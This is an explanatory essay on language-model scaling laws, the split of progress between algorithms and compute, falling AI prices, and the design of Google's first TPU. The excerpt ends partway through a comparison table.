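A language model learns by predicting the next token. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln p over a large amount of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one in ten gives a loss of 2.3, and one in five gives 1.6.

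Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and others had approved. Three formulas fitted the results:

- L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 when only the size of the model limits it
- L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 when only the amount of text limits it
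- L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 when compute is the limit and the developer divides it well. Here C is in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

The loss falls as a power law of both parameters and compute, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by 5%, and ten times the compute reduces it by 11%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of its width to its depth 40-fold, the loss changed by only a few percent. The type of network did matter, since LSTMs matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones.

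Developers paid most attention to the advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of training text only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 followed this pattern, with 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter.

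The formulas could not all hold indefinitely. If the amount of training text grows that slowly, the loss that the compute formula predicts eventually falls below the minimum that the text formula gives. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that transformers might reach their best possible performance there. GPT-4 used more than 20 times that much compute and was still much better than its predecessors.

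### What Chinchilla corrected

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and picked the model with the lowest loss at every level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes at each. Models that were too small or too large both did worse, and the low point in between grew as C^0.49.
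- They fitted one formula to all the results, which gave C^0.46.

The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text.

All three methods suggest that the model and its training text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute means roughly 3.2 times as much of each. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly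 and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also takes about a quarter as much compute to run.

This comparison slightly overstates the new recipe's advantage. Chinchilla also used an improved training method, which on its own clearly helped a smaller model, and it trained on four times as much text, so it was more likely to have seen the test questions. A fairer test used the same training method and 10^21 operations for each model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model, the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, beat the 4.7-billion-parameter model based on Kaplan's recommendation.

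Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on Kaplan's learning rate, which sets how much the program adjusts the weights at each step. Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same long schedule in every run, however short. But Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the set-up one step at a time:

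| Set-up | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | C^0.84 |
| Count the operations in the last layer | C^0.71 |
| Shorten the period in which the learning rate first rises | C^0.60 |
| Match the later fall in the learning rate to each run | C^0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and learning rate for each model, without the later fall | C^0.50 |

Kaplan's team got 0.88 before adjusting for batch size, and published 0.73. Hoffmann's explanation accounts for only a small step, from 0.60 to 0.57. The largest step came from including the last layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for every possible token. This layer accounts for most of the compute in the smallest models, so leaving it out made small models seem to need far less compute than they did, and made the best model size seem to grow too steeply with compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling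 Laws* (2024) also traces the error to uncounted parameters and small models.

The Chinchilla paper contained a mistake of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of its data points from a published graph and found that its formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the published version worse. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The corrected version agrees with the other two methods on about 20:

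L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found parameter counts that were off by up to 15%, but correcting them left the ratio at about 20. The rule of thumb is therefore more reliable than the formula's exact numbers. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that small choices in the fitting can change the conclusions and that many papers do not report those choices.

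### Diminishing returns

The corrected formula shows what more compute buys. The table starts with Chinchilla and divides each increase equally between parameters and text.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor of 1.817 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
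| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third. Halving it takes about 50 times the compute, or two and a half years of fivefold annual growth. All three rows extrapolate beyond the models used to fit the formula, the largest of which had 16 billion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such laws are local fits whose slope can change outside the measured range.

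A small change in loss can still make a large difference to what a model can do. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, all of which must be right, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the proof in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 61% of attempts. Such steps may be a tiny part of ordinary text, so the average loss would barely change.

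The corrected formula puts the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla at 2.000 and 1.974, a difference of 1.3%, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. The gains were also uneven. Chinchilla did 18 points better than Gopher in conceptual physics and five points worse in college mathematics, and no one could have predicted from the loss which subjects would improve.

Test scores are an imperfect guide to useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's staff gave six models real tasks from their own jobs, according to its *Our latest work*. None met the standard they expect of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

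### Compute for running models

Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, since there is no backpropagation. A model trained on D tokens therefore matches its training compute after processing 3D tokens in operation, or 4.2 trillion for Chinchilla. The Chinchilla rule accounts only for training compute.

A developer who expects heavy use can save compute overall by training a smaller model for longer. By the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size could reach the same loss with 3.6 trillion training tokens, or about 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute, but each token processed in use would take half as much, so the savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens.

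Since 2024, developers have also used inference compute to get better answers. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, tries alternatives and checks its work before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

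In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that applying reinforcement learning to a language model already trained on text raised its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Letting the model answer each question 64 times and taking the most common answer raised the score to 86.7%, with no further training. The model had also learned to write much longer answers, so part of the first gain came from using more compute at inference.

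Reinforcement learning complicates estimates of training compute because the model generates its own training text. For a model with N parameters, each token takes 2N operations to generate and 6N to train on. If a 70-billion-parameter model makes 64 attempts at each of 100,000 problems, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, the total is 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or 6% of the compute used to train Chinchilla. These quantities are illustrative, but they show that the compute used for reinforcement learning can start small and grow a lot before it rivals the original training.

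Longer reasoning increases the compute needed for each answer. A 20,000-token answer takes at least 40 times as much compute as a 500-token one, and more if the model compares each token with all earlier ones, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. The amount of extra compute depends on the model's design. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, in September 2026 the delay before the first word of an answer grew with the square of the input's length for two GPT-5.6 models but almost in proportion to it for two Claude 5 models.

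Progress sped up after reasoning models appeared. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Developers also improved their data and methods over the same period, so the difference may not be due to reasoning alone. Training compute kept growing at about the same rate while progress sped up, so compute alone has become a poorer guide to what models can do.

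Demand for inference compute has grown accordingly. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. By November, capacity for agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

Before GPT-3 existed, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that make use of computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers design their programs as if computing power were fixed, so building in knowledge looks like the best approach, but within a few years far more power becomes available. Sutton singled out two general methods, search and learning. He also wanted researchers to stop building in simple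 theories of things like space and objects, and to build in only methods that can discover such things.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, replied within days in a blog post called *A Better Lesson*. Brooks argued that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. People design the networks and label the data, and they build into convolutional networks the knowledge that an object looks the same wherever it is in a picture. He also pointed out that Moore's law was slowing and Dennard scaling had ended, and said that any fair comparison should count all the human effort and computing a solution requires.

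Sutton's prediction that general methods would improve with more computing power has held up well. Transformers contain no rules of grammar and no theory of objects, and they improved steadily as developers made them larger. Reasoning models combine learning with something close to search. His explanation, that computing keeps getting cheaper, fits the period from the 1950s to 2010, when training compute grew at about the rate of Moore's law. But cheaper computing accounts for only about a sixth to a quarter of the growth since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending. Sutton called the arrival of more computing power inevitable, which reasonably describes a price trend that lasted for decades but not companies' willingness to spend 3.5 times as much every year.

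Brooks was right that ingenuity still mattered. OpenAI found that the transformer beat an earlier translation system with 1/61 of the training compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same compute because its designers divided it better between model size and training data. In Kaplan's experiments, LSTMs trained on the same text as transformers did worse on long passages. But companies made up for slower improvement in chips by spending more, so training compute was not held back in the way Brooks's point about Moore's law might suggest.

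Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's "A Better Lesson" disagree less than their titles imply. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule are clever ideas about how to learn, which Sutton wanted, and neither contains facts about language or the world. Convolutional networks are a better example for Brooks, since they build in a fact about images. Training data is a harder case for Sutton, because language models depend on a vast amount of human knowledge even though no programmer wrote it into them. People wrote the text the models learn from, and Kaplan's experiments used web pages that Reddit users had approved of.

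## How much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms

Sutton and Brooks argued about better methods and more computing power without measuring how much each had contributed. Since 2020, several groups have tried to measure this through algorithmic efficiency. A method is more efficient if it needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. By most estimates, the compute needed to get the same result from a language model falls by a factor of two to ten each year. But experiments from 2025 suggest that much of this gain appears only in large training runs. If so, the contributions of better algorithms and more compute can't be cleanly separated.

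### What compute leaves unexplained

If a new method reaches the old method's result with a quarter of the compute, its algorithmic efficiency is four times as high. Researchers multiply this gain by the compute a developer used and call the product effective compute. A developer with ten times the compute and a method four times as efficient gets the result the old method would have reached with 40 times the compute.

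The direct way to measure the gain from better algorithms is to train models with an old and a new method side by side. This takes little compute for small networks, but nobody has trained a network from 2012 at modern scale, and companies keep many of their recent methods secret. Most estimates therefore start from existing models. As Anson Ho explained in an Epoch AI newsletter of February 2026, the researcher needs to know each model's training compute, performance and release date. The researcher then fits a formula to estimate how much of the improvement came from growing compute, and credits the rest to algorithms. Economists measure technical progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain.

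The measured progress that compute does not explain includes not only better algorithms but also better training data, errors in the compute estimates, and any tuning of models to the tests. Ho prefers to call this remainder "software progress" because he suspects that most of it comes from better data.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an early direct measurement of algorithmic progress in 2020. They found that the least compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. Over the same period, chips that doubled in speed every two years would have become 11 times as fast. The measurement is solid, but it covers a single target that was already seven years old, so it shows little about how much the newest methods helped the best networks of 2019.

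In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a formula to many image-recognition networks. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, and that better algorithms had contributed about as much to progress on ImageNet as more compute.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI applied this approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected 231 language models, with their sizes, the amount of text used to train them, and their scores at predicting standard collections of text. The basic form of their model takes the Chinchilla formula and lets both parameters and text become more effective with time:

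L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since the start of the data, g is the yearly improvement in how well models use their parameters, and h is the improvement in how well they use text. The rate of algorithmic progress follows in three steps:

1. To keep the loss constant, a developer in year t can divide the number of parameters by e^(gt) and the amount of text by e^(ht).
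2. Training compute is about 6ND, so it falls by a factor of e^((g+h)t).
3. It therefore halves every ln 2 ÷ (g + h) years.

The training compute needed to reach a given level of performance was estimated to halve every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which makes models 2.8 times as efficient each year. The transformer accounted for almost two years' worth of this progress and the Chinchilla rule for 8 to 16 months' worth.

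Compute grew even faster than algorithmic efficiency. Ho and his co-authors credited 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to more compute and data, and 5% to 40% to new algorithms. The share credited to algorithms fell after about 2018, when spending on large training runs rose sharply.

The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any date. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, objected that this is false and that it matters, because laboratories with better methods may also have larger budgets. In that case, the fit cannot separate the effects of the two. According to Ho, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the published one. The original interval of 5 to 14 months also looks too narrow. It corresponds to a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, while a later calculation with updated data gave 1.5 to 64 times.

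### Taking the improvements out again

The 2024 estimate implies that efficiency rose by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If that is right, it should be possible to find the inventions responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find them by removing inventions from a modern network one at a time.

Their starting point for the older period was the LSTM, the recurrent network that the transformer replaced. An LSTM keeps its summary of the text so far in a list of numbers, its memory. Earlier recurrent networks rewrote the whole memory at every step and soon lost track of the beginning of a sentence. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's LSTM of 1997 protects the memory with gates, which are learned functions with values between 0 and 1. In the form that became standard,

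new memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × new content).

An item keeps 37% of its strength after 100 tokens if the forget gate is 0.99, but only 0.003% if the gate is 0.9. The network learns from its training text which items to give the higher value.

Gundlach and colleagues ran the removal experiments on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component with its predecessor, retrained the network, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

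| Modern component | Compute saved at small scale |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's adjustment | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each unit | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 times |

The combined gain from these changes is smaller than the product of their separate gains. The separate estimates for four of the changes multiply to a factor of 3.55, but when the team reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33 (or 2.7 when comparing single training runs instead of fitted curves). The whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a gain of 7.9, although the separate estimates multiply to 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern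 car. The engine would run worse there than it did in the Model T, so the test exaggerates how much the newer engine contributed.

They could not test everything, so they took some factors from other papers: two for mixture-of-experts networks (which use only some of their weights for each token), about three for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With these included, the total came to about 76, while the 2024 estimate was 290 times larger.

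### Why a gain can grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then looked for the missing factor in larger runs. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute C. An early transformer, without the later components, served as a check. The loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 was:

- LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067
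- Early transformer: 74.9 / C^0.089
- Modern transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the later components save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, because the LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller.

To see why, write the old method's loss above the floor as P/C^a and the new method's as Q/C^b, with b larger than a.

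1. The two methods perform equally well when P/C_old^a = Q/C_new^b.
2. Solving for the old method's compute gives C_old = (P/Q)^(1/a) × C_new^(b/a).
3. The gain is C_old ÷ C_new, which equals a constant times C_new^(b/a − 1).

If the exponents are equal, C_new is raised to the power zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is 1.2 times the old, the gain grows as C_new^0.2, so a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1000^0.2, or about 4. The modern transformer's exponent is 1.39 times the LSTM's, so the same increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 15.

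The factor of 4 applies when the new method's compute increases a thousandfold. If the old method's compute increases a thousandfold instead, the gain grows as C_old^(1 − a/b), and the factor is 3.2.

With the compute typical of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the fitted curves give the following gains over an LSTM. Because the gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

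| Change | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data and many small inventions could explain the difference. A laboratory limited to 10^16 operations would have gained about 20-fold over the same period, less than the 32-fold gain that hardware provides in ten years if it doubles every two years.

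The finding that the exponents differ is better supported than any of these totals. The table's results are extrapolated to more than 10,000 times the compute used in the largest experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% up or down, keeping the curves fixed at a point inside the measured range, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also note that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap.

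The headline figure also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. On the published curves, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times the compute to match an early transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations. But if the LSTM is the one trained with that amount, an early transformer could match it with about 1/230 of the compute. The paper's formal definition uses the second comparison, but its combined gain for the first two rows, 1,309, is close to the result of the first.

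The Chinchilla row uses the formula Hoffmann and colleagues originally published, which had a fitting error. The corrected formula gives 2.4 instead of 3.7. The correction would raise the transformer's share but leave the total unchanged, because Gundlach and colleagues measured well-scaled transformers and then split the credit.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This drop is harder to explain on this account. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of the drop came from the switch from LSTMs. Some of it may come from faster code for the same operations, but the figure suggests that the small changes, or better data, add up to more than the removal experiments found.

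### Methods designed for growing budgets

Researchers choose their methods partly to suit their machines, so the 20-fold gain at 10^16 operations does not show that algorithms improved slowly and compute accounted for the rest of the progress. The transformer, for example, suited its designers' chips, which could handle thousands of tokens at once. If budgets had stayed at 10^16 operations, researchers would have had good reason to look for methods that worked well at that size, and might have found a larger gain. Testing modern methods on tiny budgets has a problem similar to one Christiano warned about in chess, where running a modern program on a 1994 PC mixes up better software with adaptation to better hardware.

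By the same argument, some of the credit for the transformer belongs to the growth of compute. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. It looked unimportant when it appeared in 2019, because researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, but it later became standard in several large models. Josephson's group found that three improvements that work at any size together cut the compute needed for a 165-million-parameter model by a factor of 3.5, compared with a factor of 10 to 50 for the transformer at large scale.

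Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, doubts that discovery depends so heavily on the largest runs. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few laboratories can afford a frontier run. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top chips, more than most outsiders will ever have. That seems right, but Josephson also concedes by this answer that a laboratory can find the next method without training a frontier model.

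Ho, whose own 2024 estimate was at stake, accepted in February 2026 that scale-dependent methods probably explain a good part of the measured progress. He was not convinced that they explain all of it. He objected to extrapolating across five powers of ten from a single paper, and pointed out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. (Epoch AI's later figures, with training compute for the largest language models growing about fivefold a year since 2020, weaken this second objection.)

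Ho suggests better data as an alternative explanation. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency rose tenfold a year, the later model's methods would have to be a million times as efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain that gain, but their training text does, since developers now filter it heavily and generate some of it with other models. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute.

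Estimates of algorithmic progress from distillation depend heavily on whether they count the compute used to train the teacher model. The student alone used less than one-thirtieth of the original compute, but the student and teacher together used 103% of it. Distillation therefore saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has many students. Ho does not consider the question settled, because some estimates that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress. His best guess is that progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, when the training that follows the main run is included.

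### Leading and catching up

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed a different weakness of the older estimates, which is that most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. They put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, not compute, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and the reasoning test WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the formula predicts that GPT-4 will score 83% on it. The formula also lets researchers compare two models that were scored on different tests, using other models that were scored on both.

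When progress was measured by capability instead of text-prediction loss, the main estimate was that efficiency grew sixfold a year. Two other methods applied to the same data gave tenfold and twentyfold. The capability measure includes some of the benefit of reasoning training, which the 2024 estimate of 2.8-fold a year left out, so part of the increase reflects a broader definition of progress. A single score per model also does not show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that uses images.

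In 2025, Aaron Scher estimated how much less compute developers need each year to match a level of AI capability that someone has already reached. The estimates ranged from about 16 to 60 times less each year. Ho lists Scher's median as 16 and overall guess as 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Catch-up estimates take a capability level and fit a trend to successive models that reached it with less compute. Critics, including Ho, object that many of these trends rest on a handful of models. One level gave an improvement of 30,000-fold a year. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that would mean an improvement of 5^12-fold a year, or about 244 million-fold. Medians reduce the effect of such cases. But a follower can also copy published methods, learn from the leader's outputs and aim at known tests, none of which would have helped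 the leader get there first. A catch-up rate of 20 therefore does not imply that the frontier moves as if compute had grown 20-fold.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on the MMLU benchmark. From this simpler comparison and similar ones between GPT models, Ho estimates a lower rate of progress, with algorithmic efficiency improving two to five times a year.

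### Falling prices at fixed performance

The price of running a model can fall for reasons unrelated to training. Chips get cheaper, engineers use them more efficiently, models become smaller or produce shorter answers, and competition cuts profit margins. Price studies therefore measure the combined benefit to buyers of all these changes.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's benchmark data, puts the fall at a factor of five to ten a year. Its first version also tried to isolate the effect of algorithms by looking only at open models, where competition keeps margins low, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. That left a fall of about threefold a year, close to the 2024 estimate for training, although this figure is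 for running models.

In a larger study published by Epoch AI in September 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye report that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter. That compounds to a 13-fold fall over a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on the science test GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question with an OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 a question.

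The price in that example fell about 80-fold a year, much faster than average, because prices fall fastest just after a score becomes possible. The rate starts at 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until others catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins. Progress was also uneven. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on the FrontierMath test hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

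The price-performance of AI chips improves by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times a year, so cheaper hardware explains only a small part of a 13-fold fall in price over one year. Smaller models, better software, shorter answers and lower margins account for the remaining factor of about nine.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated a far slower rate with a price index that combines 21,024 listed prices with a capability scale. The price per token for a constant level of capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. The listed prices of existing models barely changed, and nearly all of the fall came from new models that were more capable at a similar price.

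Zhu's index covers the whole market, including expensive models, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. The index also measures price per token, so it shows no saving when a model solves the same problem with a tenth of the tokens. The periods differ too, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. When Zhu tried to calculate the price of a completed task, the data did not establish a decline. However, the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's result.

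| Source | What becomes cheaper | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Training to a fixed text-prediction loss | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, compared with an LSTM at frontier budgets | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training to a fixed capability across many tests | 6 to 20 |
| Scher | Training to match a level others have reached | 16 to 60 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model at a fixed test score | 5 to 10 |
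| Roodman and Bye | The cheapest way to reach a test score | 13 |
| Zhu | A token at constant capability, across the market | 1.7 |

The catch-up figures are useful for estimating how soon a small laboratory could reproduce today's best model, while the price studies are more useful to a company choosing a model for routine work. The figures in the first three rows are the relevant ones for how much algorithms contributed on top of the growth in compute, and they differ by a factor of almost ten.

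### Shares that add up to more than the whole

Even perfect measurements would not give a unique split of progress between compute and algorithms. The table illustrates this using the fitted curves from Gundlach and colleagues. It gives the loss above the floor for two methods at two compute budgets, the larger of which is far beyond the range of their experiments.

| | 10^17 operations | 10^22 operations |
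|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.88 | 1.33 |
| Modern transformer | 2.26 | 0.78 |

On a logarithmic scale, more compute alone would have achieved 59% of the progress made by combining it with the transformer, and the transformer alone would have achieved 18%. The remaining 23% required both. Removing the transformer would therefore lose 41% of the progress, and removing the extra compute would lose 82%. These losses add up to 123% because each includes the 23% that required both.

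The Shapley value, the method behind Epoch AI's 2024 split, deals with the effect of order by averaging over the possible orders. The transformer contributes 18% if it comes first and 41% if it comes second, so it gets 30% and compute gets 70%. This divides a joint result fairly, but it does not predict what would have happened with only compute or only the transformer. The split also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Measured by the plain fall in loss, the transformer contributes 29% if it comes first and 26% if it comes second, so the two causes hardly seem to interact.

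The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM is also hard to divide between algorithms and compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it rose from about 77-fold at 2017 budgets to 1,309-fold at 2023 budgets, provided that developers scaled the transformer well. This 17-fold rise required no change to the network. Researchers who measure progress over time count it as algorithmic, while those who ask what larger budgets made possible would credit it to compute. When a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models is compared with a plain transformer instead of an LSTM, the gain stays constant at twofold.

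Despite those limits, growth rates can be roughly compared. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supply about 40% of this growth. Better price-performance of chips supplies 10% to 15%, and the rest comes from larger budgets and longer training runs. If software progress is instead tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the share of algorithms rises to almost 60% and that of cheaper chips falls to 7% to 10%.

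Those budgets also depend on the algorithms. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that when training becomes more efficient, companies usually spend more on it, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. An invention like the transformer then raises effective compute in two ways, because it makes each operation count for more and leads companies to buy more operations. The calculation above counts the second effect as spending.

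## The return of specialised AI chips since 2015

Most of the operations that AI companies pay for now run on chips designed or adapted for neural networks. Google considered special hardware as early as 2006 but decided against it, because the few programs that could use it ran almost for free on spare capacity in its data centres. It reconsidered in 2013, after projecting that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks would require it to double its data centres. It urgently began building a chip for running trained networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and took 15 months to design it and put it into service. Google kept buying graphics chips for training. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the TPU's design and early use.

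### A grid of 65,536 multipliers

The first TPU calculates mainly with 8-bit whole numbers. A trained network's weights have fractional parts, so a program has to convert them first. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, for example, the program can multiply each one by 127 and round the result. A weight of 0.3 becomes 38, which stands for 0.299. Errors this small seldom matter when a network is being used rather than trained. Multiplying 8-bit whole numbers takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers. Adding them takes a thirteenth of the energy and one thirty-eighth of the area.

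Reading a number from a large memory takes much more energy than multiplying it, even when the memory is on the same chip. The TPU therefore reads each input once and passes it along a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers. Each column belongs to one unit of the network, and each cell holds one of that unit's weights. Inputs move right and partial sums move down.

The table traces a grid of four cells. Unit A has the weights 1 and 3, and unit B has 2 and −1. The first image consists of the numbers 4 and 2, and the second of 1 and 5.

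| Tick | A, first weight | A, second weight | B, first weight | B, second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 | | | |
| 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 | 4 × 2 = 8 | |
| 3 | | 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 8 + 2 × (−1) = 6 |
| 4 | | | | 2 + 5 × (−1) = −3 |

Unit A's sums, 10 and 16, come out one tick before unit B's, 6 and −3. The real grid reads each input once and uses it in 256 cells. Engineers call this design a systolic array. The idea dates from around 1980, and the neural-network computer Synapse-1 used it in the early 1990s.

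The TPU can do 92 trillion operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately, because it performs 65,536 multiply-adds per clock cycle and runs at 700 million cycles a second. It needs very little control logic, which takes up 2% of the chip, compared with 30% for arithmetic and 37% for data buffers. The TPU has about a dozen instructions, which the host server sends to it, and one instruction can occupy part of the chip for thousands of cycles. It has no caches and no circuits for reordering instructions.

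### Google's own comparison

Jouppi and colleagues ran six of Google's production neural networks on three chips that were in its data centres in 2015: the TPU, an 18-core Intel Haswell processor, and one of the two chips in an Nvidia K80 graphics card. The table gives each chip's speed as a multiple of the Intel processor's.

| Network | K80 chip | TPU |
|---|---|---|
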